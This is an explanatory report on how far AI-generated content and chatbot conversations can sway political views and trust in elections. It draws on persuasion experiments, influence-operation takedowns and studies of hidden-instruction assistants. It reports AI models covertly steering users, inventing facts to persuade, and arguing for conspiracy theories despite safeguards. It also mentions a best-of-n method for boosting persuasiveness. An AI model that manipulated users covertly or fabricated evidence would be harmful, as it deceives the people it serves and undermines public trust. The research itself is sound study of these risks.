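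Supporters pay attention to a leader and tend to give that leader the benefit of the doubt. A president who says an election was rigged also appears to have inside knowledge, unlike an unknown account. Journalists repeat what presidents say, and local politicians and activists copy it, so supporters hear the claim from several people who seem to agree. The claim is also about the election itself, whereas the Internet Research Agency's posts covered many subjects, and a reader could believe one of them without thinking any worse of the people who count votes.

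Researchers have long suspected that people receive political messages through others they trust. The International Observatory on Information and Democracy describes a "two-step flow" model, in which opinion leaders pass on and interpret the news for their followers. Researchers developed it in response to an older theory that everyone exposed to a message reacts in much the same way. The American results fit the two-step model better, because the same fraud claims affected Trump's supporters far more than other people.

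Berlinski's and Clayton's experiments do not prove that the messenger was responsible for the effect, because neither showed one group a fraud claim from a trusted leader and another group the same claim from a stranger. After years of hearing about fraud from their own side, Republicans may have been ready to believe in it whoever alleged it.

The Russian campaign also benefited from some existing trust, since most of its posts reached people through shares by ordinary accounts they already followed. By election day, these shares accounted for 75–80% of exposures. Even so, Eady and colleagues found no meaningful change in attitudes. A retweet from an acquaintance evidently doesn't have the same influence as a president's speech, and it may add little when the reader already agrees with the message.

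### What cheaper content would add

A group like the Internet Research Agency could use generative AI to write far more posts with far fewer staff, but a shortage of posts does not seem to have limited the agency in 2016. Its posts could already reach tens of millions of people, and most of those people received too few to notice or already agreed with them. If it had sent nine times as many, the average participant would have received about as many Russian posts as posts from American politicians. The extra posts would still have come from strangers, and most would probably have gone to the same small group of committed partisans.

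Cheaper writing would add little for a leader like Trump, who already had an audience that trusted him. AI could still help leaders, for instance by producing material that makes a false claim look better documented. It could also help a minor politician or local activist who has loyal followers but no staff, a case that neither the Russian campaign nor the experiments on Trump covers.

Past disinformation is a weaker guide to AI that people talk to. Unlike the tweets Russian trolls posted in 2016, a chatbot can answer a user's objections and give them advice every day. If people come to trust a chatbot as they trust a well-informed friend, it could become a source in its own right. Lower writing costs alone would not create that trust.

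## What AI makes cheap and what stays scarce

A persuasion campaign has to write and translate messages, make images and voices, run accounts, hold conversations, reach an audience and be believed. AI has made most of this work much cheaper, but it has done little to lower the cost of reaching people or winning their trust.

| Step | How far AI lowers the cost |
|---|---|
| Writing | Nearly to zero for short texts |
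| Translating | Nearly to zero between widely spoken languages, less certain for small ones |
| Making images and voices | A lot, since one person can do without actors and a film crew |
| Running accounts | Partly, since AI can write the posts but platforms still remove fake accounts |
| Holding conversations | To about 5 cents each |
| Reaching an audience | Very little |
| Being believed | Little, although fluent writing helps an impostor |

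The 5-cent figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a study in which chatbots argued with Americans about immigration and other issues. The 5 cents covers the computing for a whole conversation, in which the chatbot typically wrote 250 to 300 words. At 10 cents a word, a translator would charge at least $25 for that much text. Campaigns can now treat short pieces of writing as free, so further price cuts will hardly matter to them.

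### Images and voices in campaign advertising

American campaigns used AI openly in 2026. In late May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported 33 political ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI, with at least $19.7 million spent on them. By 4 September, the project had found 164 such ads, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

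These are undercounts, because the researchers relied on news reports, disclaimers and what they could see in the ads. They would probably miss a chatbot-written script read by an actor. Some of the growth may also come from a wider search, since they were looking for deepfakes in May and had added other AI visuals by September.

AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. Sponsors had spent almost $3 billion on political ads by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the AI ads identified by September made up less than 3% of spending. These AI ads cost almost half a million dollars each on average, and most of that probably went on showing them. AI can save a campaign the cost of a film crew, but it doesn't lower the price of airtime.

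Cost held campaigns back, but so did fear of a bad reaction from the media and the public. That fear made campaigns wary of generative AI, according to a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact. Their caution may be fading. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was making it seem normal.

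Nate Persily of Stanford University told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the public increasingly doubts what elite institutions present as fact, and that AI makes this worse. He may be right, but the count of ads that used AI doesn't establish this, because it includes ads that only used AI to improve a picture and doesn't measure what viewers thought of elections afterwards.

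### What it costs to persuade one person

Chen's team studied whether campaigns get more for their money from chatbots than from ordinary advertising. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the estimates published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* as $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The paper's earlier 2025 version gives $74 as the upper chatbot estimate and shows how the team calculated it.

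"Per voter" here means per extra person who supports a policy about five weeks after the conversation and would otherwise have opposed it or been undecided. This is a net count, after subtracting anyone the chatbot put off the policy. The term is a little misleading, because nobody measured votes.

An experiment with 5,198 Americans in December 2024 tested how well a chatbot could build support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model instructed to argue for the policy. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for it, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.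 In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a newer model with real campaign ads on three issues and found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

An effect of 5 points means one extra supporter for every 20 conversations. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to talk: ads on Meta's platforms, similar ads that offered $1 for a chat, and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

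They assumed that an ordinary YouTube ad would have one-hundredth of the effect that the teacher's video had in the experiment, where participants had to watch and pay attention. That is 0.05 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals say 1,000 views cost about $50.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Needed for one extra supporter | Cost of one extra supporter |
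|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 2,000 views | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 20 conversations | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 20 conversations | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 20 conversations | $48 |

This comparison favors chatbots because Chen's team assumed that only 1% of the video's effect would survive in a real campaign, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%. At 14%, a YouTube ad would win one extra supporter for about every 143 views, at a cost of about $7.

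Chen and colleagues did not discount their estimate of the chatbot's effect for real-world use, even though people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific. If a real conversation were half as persuasive as one in the experiment, an extra supporter would cost $96 to $147. They state these assumptions openly and call the calculation a bounding exercise. On less extreme assumptions, ordinary ads could easily be cheaper.

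The 5-point figure also doesn't quite match the paper's appendix, which puts the five-week effect on the college fees question at about 7 points. The average for three related questions is close to 5. Using 7 would lower the cost of both methods by about 30%, so the comparison between them would not change.

Computing accounts for only $1 of the chatbot's cost of $48 to $74 per extra supporter, which covers twenty conversations at 5 cents each. Nearly all the rest goes to getting people to talk to it. The first set of Meta ads cost $199.74, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people said anything to the chatbot, enough for about three extra supporters. Even when the researchers offered $1, 59% of the people who opened the chat typed nothing.

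AI still costs less than paying people to do the talking. Suppose a human caller earns $20 an hour and has six conversations an hour. Each conversation costs $3.33 in wages, on top of the $3.63 that Chen's team spent on ads to find each willing person. Replacing the caller with a chatbot cuts the total roughly in half, from about $7 to $3.68. Cheaper computing can't halve it again, because computing accounts for only 5 cents of it. A more persuasive chatbot could halve the cost per person persuaded, and the two models in the study are now old.

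Chen's team also concluded that ordinary advertising is easier to scale up. In a month, a YouTube campaign could reach an estimated 42 million people and win 21,000 extra supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500. Meta has many more users, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 supporters.

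That is more than the YouTube campaign would win, but only because the Meta ad would reach three times as many people. Per million people reached, YouTube would win 500 supporters and the chatbot about 440, so on these figures ordinary ads have only a slight advantage. If the median expert is right, YouTube would win about 7,000 per million, and the advantage would be large.

The study gives no price for lowering someone's trust in an election. Many people have no firm opinion on college fees, and talking them out of believing a vote count could be much harder.

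### How covert campaigns find an audience

Covert propagandists can't easily advertise nationally under their own name, so they have to find an audience in other ways. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the groups it catches using ChatGPT for covert propaganda. When the first report came out, Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator, said such groups still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024).

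Fake social media accounts still have trouble reaching an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to help run and expand sets of accounts. Their posts did not spread meaningfully beyond those accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) gives more detail on one of these campaigns, in which the users made short comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. Most got little or no response.

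An Iranian group did better by getting its work into real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes how the group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets carried almost 100 of the articles, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The stories themselves were not necessarily all made up.

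The same group posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, and hardly anyone responded. OpenAI rates how far a campaign spreads on a scale from 1 to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the articles scored 4 and the comments scored 2. The people, the software and much of the subject matter were the same, so the articles probably spread further because the outlets that ran them already had readers.

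AI gave the Iranians convincing English. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a group like this would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. At least one outlet was easy to get into, however, because one of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone and that staff do not check before publication. AI does not seem to have helped the Iranians by increasing their output. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the first article to July 2025 and the last to October 2026, which works out at six or seven a month, as many as one hard-working freelancer could write.

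The campaign that spread furthest relied on AI even less. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees produced most of its material themselves, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had sent Peruvian schools an email that pretended to be from an education authority in Lima. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation a 5, the highest rating it had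 given so far, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Anyone could have written that email without AI. It worked because a school took it for an order from the authorities, and because journalists then had a real event to report. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another attempt to look respectable, by Russian users who promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. Among the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

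OpenAI sees only the groups that use its products and get caught, so it may be missing the most skilful ones. It also has an interest in showing that its products do little harm. And these campaigns were mostly about Ukraine, Iran and trade, so even the successful ones provide little evidence about trust in elections.

### Was a shortage of content ever the problem?

Misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI and elections go beyond the evidence. People have limited attention, most see little political news, and propagandists were rarely short of material. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale.

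Good evidence suggests that posting more does not by itself win a receptive audience, at least when the posts come from strangers. The Russian campaign of 2016 had plenty of posts but few receptive readers, and the Iranians' AI-written comments drew no noticeable response. Exceptions include audiences that have to accept whatever they are sent, such as officials running a public consultation.

The point about attention also looks right, since 55 of 14,523 people answered Chen's chatbot. The evidence on lasting change is more mixed. More than a third of the chatbot's immediate effect remained five weeks later, so the effect can last among people who take part, but getting enough people to take part is difficult.

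The sceptics' case is weaker if people start getting their political information from chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A campaign can't make ChatGPT argue for its candidate, but the company that runs a chatbot, or a government that controls the company, has an audience without having to buy one.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* names state control of AI development as one of the areas where AI will affect politics most, because governments could build their preferred version of events into the technology. This risk has little to do with cheap content, and it would not necessarily lower trust, since a government that controlled its citizens' chatbots would presumably use them to make itself look trustworthy. In a democracy, the greater danger to trust might come from a popular chatbot controlled by a hostile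 foreign government.

### Who had been too poor to try

The sceptics also concede that AI could make a real difference to groups with little money or skill. Some elections may have been safe only because nobody who wanted to interfere could afford to. The Iranian articles are the best evidence that AI can help such groups, since it seems to have supplied a skill that the group behind them lacked. But this is one case, and it shows only that the group could get published, which is easier than changing readers' minds.

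Small languages are a plausible example, though there is less evidence for it. A foreign group trying to influence a country whose language has only a million speakers used to need people who wrote that language well, and may have decided that such a small target wasn't worth the expense. AI translation removes much of that expense if it is good enough in that language. The cases above don't test this, because the Iranians wrote in English and Persian, and the Russians employed local people in Latin America.

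A chatbot would probably struggle to swing even a local election, another possible weak point because so few votes decide it. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI models that personalise their arguments and invent statistics, puts turnout in local council elections at around 15%. If all 20,000 eligible voters in a town saw an ad like the one that offered $1 for a chat, then at the response rate Chen's team found, about 177 would have a conversation and about nine would change their minds. At 15% turnout, only one or two of those nine would vote.

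Cheap AI content could matter more for someone the town already listens to, such as the administrator of a popular local Facebook group. The administrator could use AI to produce a professional-looking report alleging that the council rigged a vote, and share it with the group's members without buying an ad. The town may have no local newspaper left to check the claim.

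## How far conversation with AI changes political views

Few people will talk politics with a campaign's chatbot, but those who do often shift their views. In large experiments, one conversation moved opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, usually more for unfamiliar issues than for famous candidates. Most of the change disappeared within months. When a chatbot slipped political arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks, the effect was very small. Nearly all of this research measured views on policies or candidates, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in elections or parliaments.

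### How a persuasion experiment works

These studies assign participants at random, as in the invented example of the election-fraud article. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with an AI model that researchers have told to argue for a particular position. The comparison group chats with the model about something unrelated or has no conversation.

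An effect of 8 points on this scale could come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Counting the share of people who support a policy can give a much bigger number for the same conversation, because a small move is enough to take someone from neutral to mild support.

The largest experiments of this kind are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

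Across all the versions tested, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points overall and 26 points among those who had disagreed.

AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. In British experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written, and for the later GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The British experiments were much larger, so they are probably the better guide.

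Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o. They had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. A group with little money could do the same without a big company's chatbot and its safeguards.

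### Policies move more than famous candidates

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether AI could change how people felt about candidates. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

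Chatbots had larger effects elsewhere, moving many voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points before their 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

David Rand, who co-wrote the British and voter studies, suggested to 404 Media that new arguments had less effect on Americans because they had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump. That explanation fits the pattern across these studies, although the countries also differ in other ways.

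### Facts persuade, even when they are wrong

In the British experiments, each model randomly received one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks people about their own experiences and listens without judging them.

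The extra facts were less reliable. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Rand's explanation is that when a model is pushed to produce more facts, "eventually it runs out of accurate facts" and starts making things up.

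The errors do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that honest campaigns could check their chatbots' facts without necessarily losing much influence, though dishonest campaigns have little reason to do so. In the voter study, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the truth. Rand thinks this difference came from the internet text the models were trained on.

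Telling a model to pile up facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 points to 11. In individual conversations, they found almost no link between citing evidence and changing someone's mind. Suggesting something practical to do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, though a model may make such suggestions mainly to people who already seem convinced.

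The same researchers found that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign videos, which had matched an older Claude model in 2024. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat had seven exchanges, so the chatbots' advantage may come partly from having more time.

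### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could out-persuade expert humans on ten British policy issues. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

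| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

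The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is good evidence that the volume of material gives AI its advantage. It is weaker evidence that the facts themselves persuade people, because the limit also made the replies shorter and slower. The rules may also have handicapped the debaters, who could not paste in prepared answers.

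Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied.

The AI also persuaded people to donate small amounts of money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some or all of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

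These effects faded a great deal. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the voter study. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2026 contest five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, a change that lasts for months is unlikely to be just people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

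### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mainly for their own purposes. They built an assistant that worked much like ChatGPT and invited almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

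The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of the policy. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but their final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

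The hidden instruction was mild. The model was to bring up basic income only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in one or two sentences.

Velez and his co-authors expected almost everyone to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had a conversation that mentioned basic income. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, the share had risen to 60%.

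| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 0.034 SD effect only just met the researchers' standard for ruling out chance. The 1-point change in support did not meet it, because its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. The interval for the open conversation was 17 to 25 points.

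### Why the hidden argument did so little

The average effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side. This is lower than 60% partly because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without taking that side. If a passing remark worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), but it was a fifth of that.

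The effect on people who heard the argument was 0.068 SD, calculated by dividing the average effect by the share of people reached, as in the earlier example of the email about election fraud. Passing remarks were evidently much less persuasive than a proper discussion. The hidden material typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but their opinions moved no further.

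So persuasion was limited by a lack of exposure to a sustained argument, which a few stray sentences did not provide. People rarely start a conversation in which such an argument would fit. Basic income was chosen as the subject because it is relevant to work and money, yet the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the hidden group's conversations.

The comparison favours the open conversation in one way, because participants gave their opinion immediately after it, whereas the last hidden remark could have been weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was higher, at 0.14 SD. Those people may differ from the rest, but this suggests that the effect's fading over time explains some of the gap, but far from all of it.

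A hidden instruction can change people's attitudes when they do discuss the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. For some participants, they secretly told the assistant to stress the benefits. Those participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of people who got a balanced account. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and close to zero after nine.

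People in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so hidden persuasion could lose a company business. An assistant that argued harder would presumably annoy more customers.

Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Other features may have made it harder. The instruction was restrained, nobody had trained the models to be persuasive, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information. The study stopped too soon to show whether the effect on basic income lasted. Participants' trust in the assistant did not fall, but the study did not measure their trust in parliament, the courts or elections.

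### How many voters would have to talk to it

The result for the open conversation gives a rough idea of the reach a campaign would need. If each conversation raises the chance that someone supports a policy by 21 percentage points, then moving the whole electorate by one point means talking to 1/21 of it, or about 4.8%. In an electorate of 150 million, that is about 7 million conversations. The calculation depends on several generous assumptions:

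- **People who talk to the chatbot in real life are as persuadable as paid volunteers.** They would also have to pay as much attention and stay as long.
- **The campaign talks only to people who don't already agree with it.** In the experiment, the chatbot always argued against people's existing view, apart from a few who had no view either way.
- **Both sides are equally easy to move.** In fact, open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD. If support changes in proportion, a campaign against the policy would need about 4% of voters and a campaign for it about 8%.
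- **A survey answer is as good as a vote.** Everyone who changes their mind must turn out and vote accordingly.
- **Nobody else intervenes.** Rivals don't reply, and the people who change their minds don't persuade their friends.
- **Nothing fades before election day.** If 40% of the effect survives, as in the British follow-up after a month, the campaign needs about 12% of voters. If only 14% survives, as in the later follow-up, it needs about a third.

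Opinions on the issue also have to be as easy to change as opinions on basic income. A conversation with an AI shifted ratings of American presidential candidates by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. At that rate, between a third and a half of all voters would need to have such a conversation to move the electorate's average rating by one point.

A campaign without an existing audience would struggle to reach 4.8%. If it advertised to all 150 million voters and got the same response rate as the Meta ads that offered $1 for a chat, it would produce about 1.3 million conversations and move the electorate by roughly 0.2 points.

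A company with a popular chatbot is better placed. Velez and his co-authors cite a figure from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that 0.51% of Claude conversations in the United States were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. People in their hidden group averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. At Anthropic's rate, that would be one election conversation for every three users, although a few users interested in politics would probably have most of them. So the company could plausibly reach more than 4.8% of its users when they were already asking about an election. But it would have to argue openly and at length, and journalists or auditors could catch it by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking the answers for a slant.

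### What makes people harder to persuade

A short warning can roughly halve the effect of a conversation with AI on people's political views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot about housing or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a few sentences warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Their opinions changed 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%).

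Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI as a whole, which suggests it made people warier of persuasion but not of the technology. If the warning worked equally well for the basic-income conversation, a campaign would need to reach about 9% of voters instead of 4.8%.

However, a warning is unlikely to stop persuasion completely. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still shifted their views. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before the conversation, so they couldn't measure how long its protection would last. A dishonest campaign would not warn people voluntarily, so platforms, schools or governments would have to.

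Claims of political bias have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

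People who read the message beforehand changed their minds 28% less than people who read nothing. The share who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. Those who read the message also wrote more and argued back more, so it didn't make them lose interest in the conversation.

In this experiment the chatbot was trying to correct mistaken beliefs, so the accusation of bias helped people keep those beliefs. The same accusation might also protect people from a chatbot that lies. Trump already calls AI "woke", and politicians who convince their supporters that AI is biased could make those supporters harder for it to persuade, whether or not it is telling the truth.

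### What this means for trust in democracy

A chatbot that can argue about housing can also argue that parliament is corrupt, and such arguments will probably have some effect on people's views of institutions. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. If people's views really do change less on familiar subjects, an American who has heard about the 2020 election for six years may barely respond to another argument about it, but might be easier to persuade about an election commission they have never thought about.

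AI could also affect trust indirectly by changing people's views of politicians. In the German panel study described earlier, a one-SD fall in satisfaction with the chancellor preceded a fall of about 0.15 SD in trust in parliament. If that link were causal and held elsewhere, a chatbot that lowered satisfaction with a leader by 0.36 SD, as much as the open conversation moved views on basic income, would lower trust in parliament by about 0.05 SD. The fall would probably shrink as the effect faded. By comparison, reading a few tweets from politicians alleging voter fraud lowered confidence in elections by 0.1–0.2 SD.

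Those tweets came from politicians whom many readers already supported, while the persuaders in the human–AI contest were all strangers to their audience. An AI that beats a debating champion at changing strangers' minds about housing may not beat a party leader at convincing loyal supporters that an election was rigged. A leader can also repeat the claim every day. The effect of the hidden arguments about basic income did not seem to build up from week to week, but none of these studies tested months of open argument from an assistant people relied on.

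Persuasion doesn't necessarily reduce trust, either. Participants in the contest felt they had learned more from the AI than from the canvassers, and they enjoyed talking to it more. The outcome could be very different if the chatbot made claims about how officials count votes, especially as people were so bad at noticing false claims.

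## AI arguments for and against claims of election fraud

An AI model can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as effectively, on average, as it can talk them out of one. The experiments that found this did not measure confidence in elections. In a separate experiment around the 2024 American presidential election, confidence in elections rose slightly when AI was used to refute rumours of fraud.

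### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI model then argued for the theory to a random half of them and against it to the rest, and everyone rated their confidence again. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

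The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard version, but the safeguards made almost no difference. It still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant's certainty that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supplied made-up evidence.

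| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
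| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok and was no less persuasive, which fits the British finding that inventing information does not make a model more persuasive. In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth, which the averages do not show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

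Participants did not seem to think less of the AI for making misleading arguments. In the first two experiments, they rated the case for the theory as stronger and more informative than the case against it. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but in the first experiment it rose more after the misleading kind.

A claim that officials stole an election is also a story about a secret plot, so an AI could probably promote it in much the same way. But these experiments included only undecided people, and many Americans already have firm views on whether the 2020 election was fair.

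Political affiliation did not reliably predict how far people's views shifted, whereas politicians' fraud claims mainly affected their own supporters. This suggests that an AI could persuade people who would ignore a party leader. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

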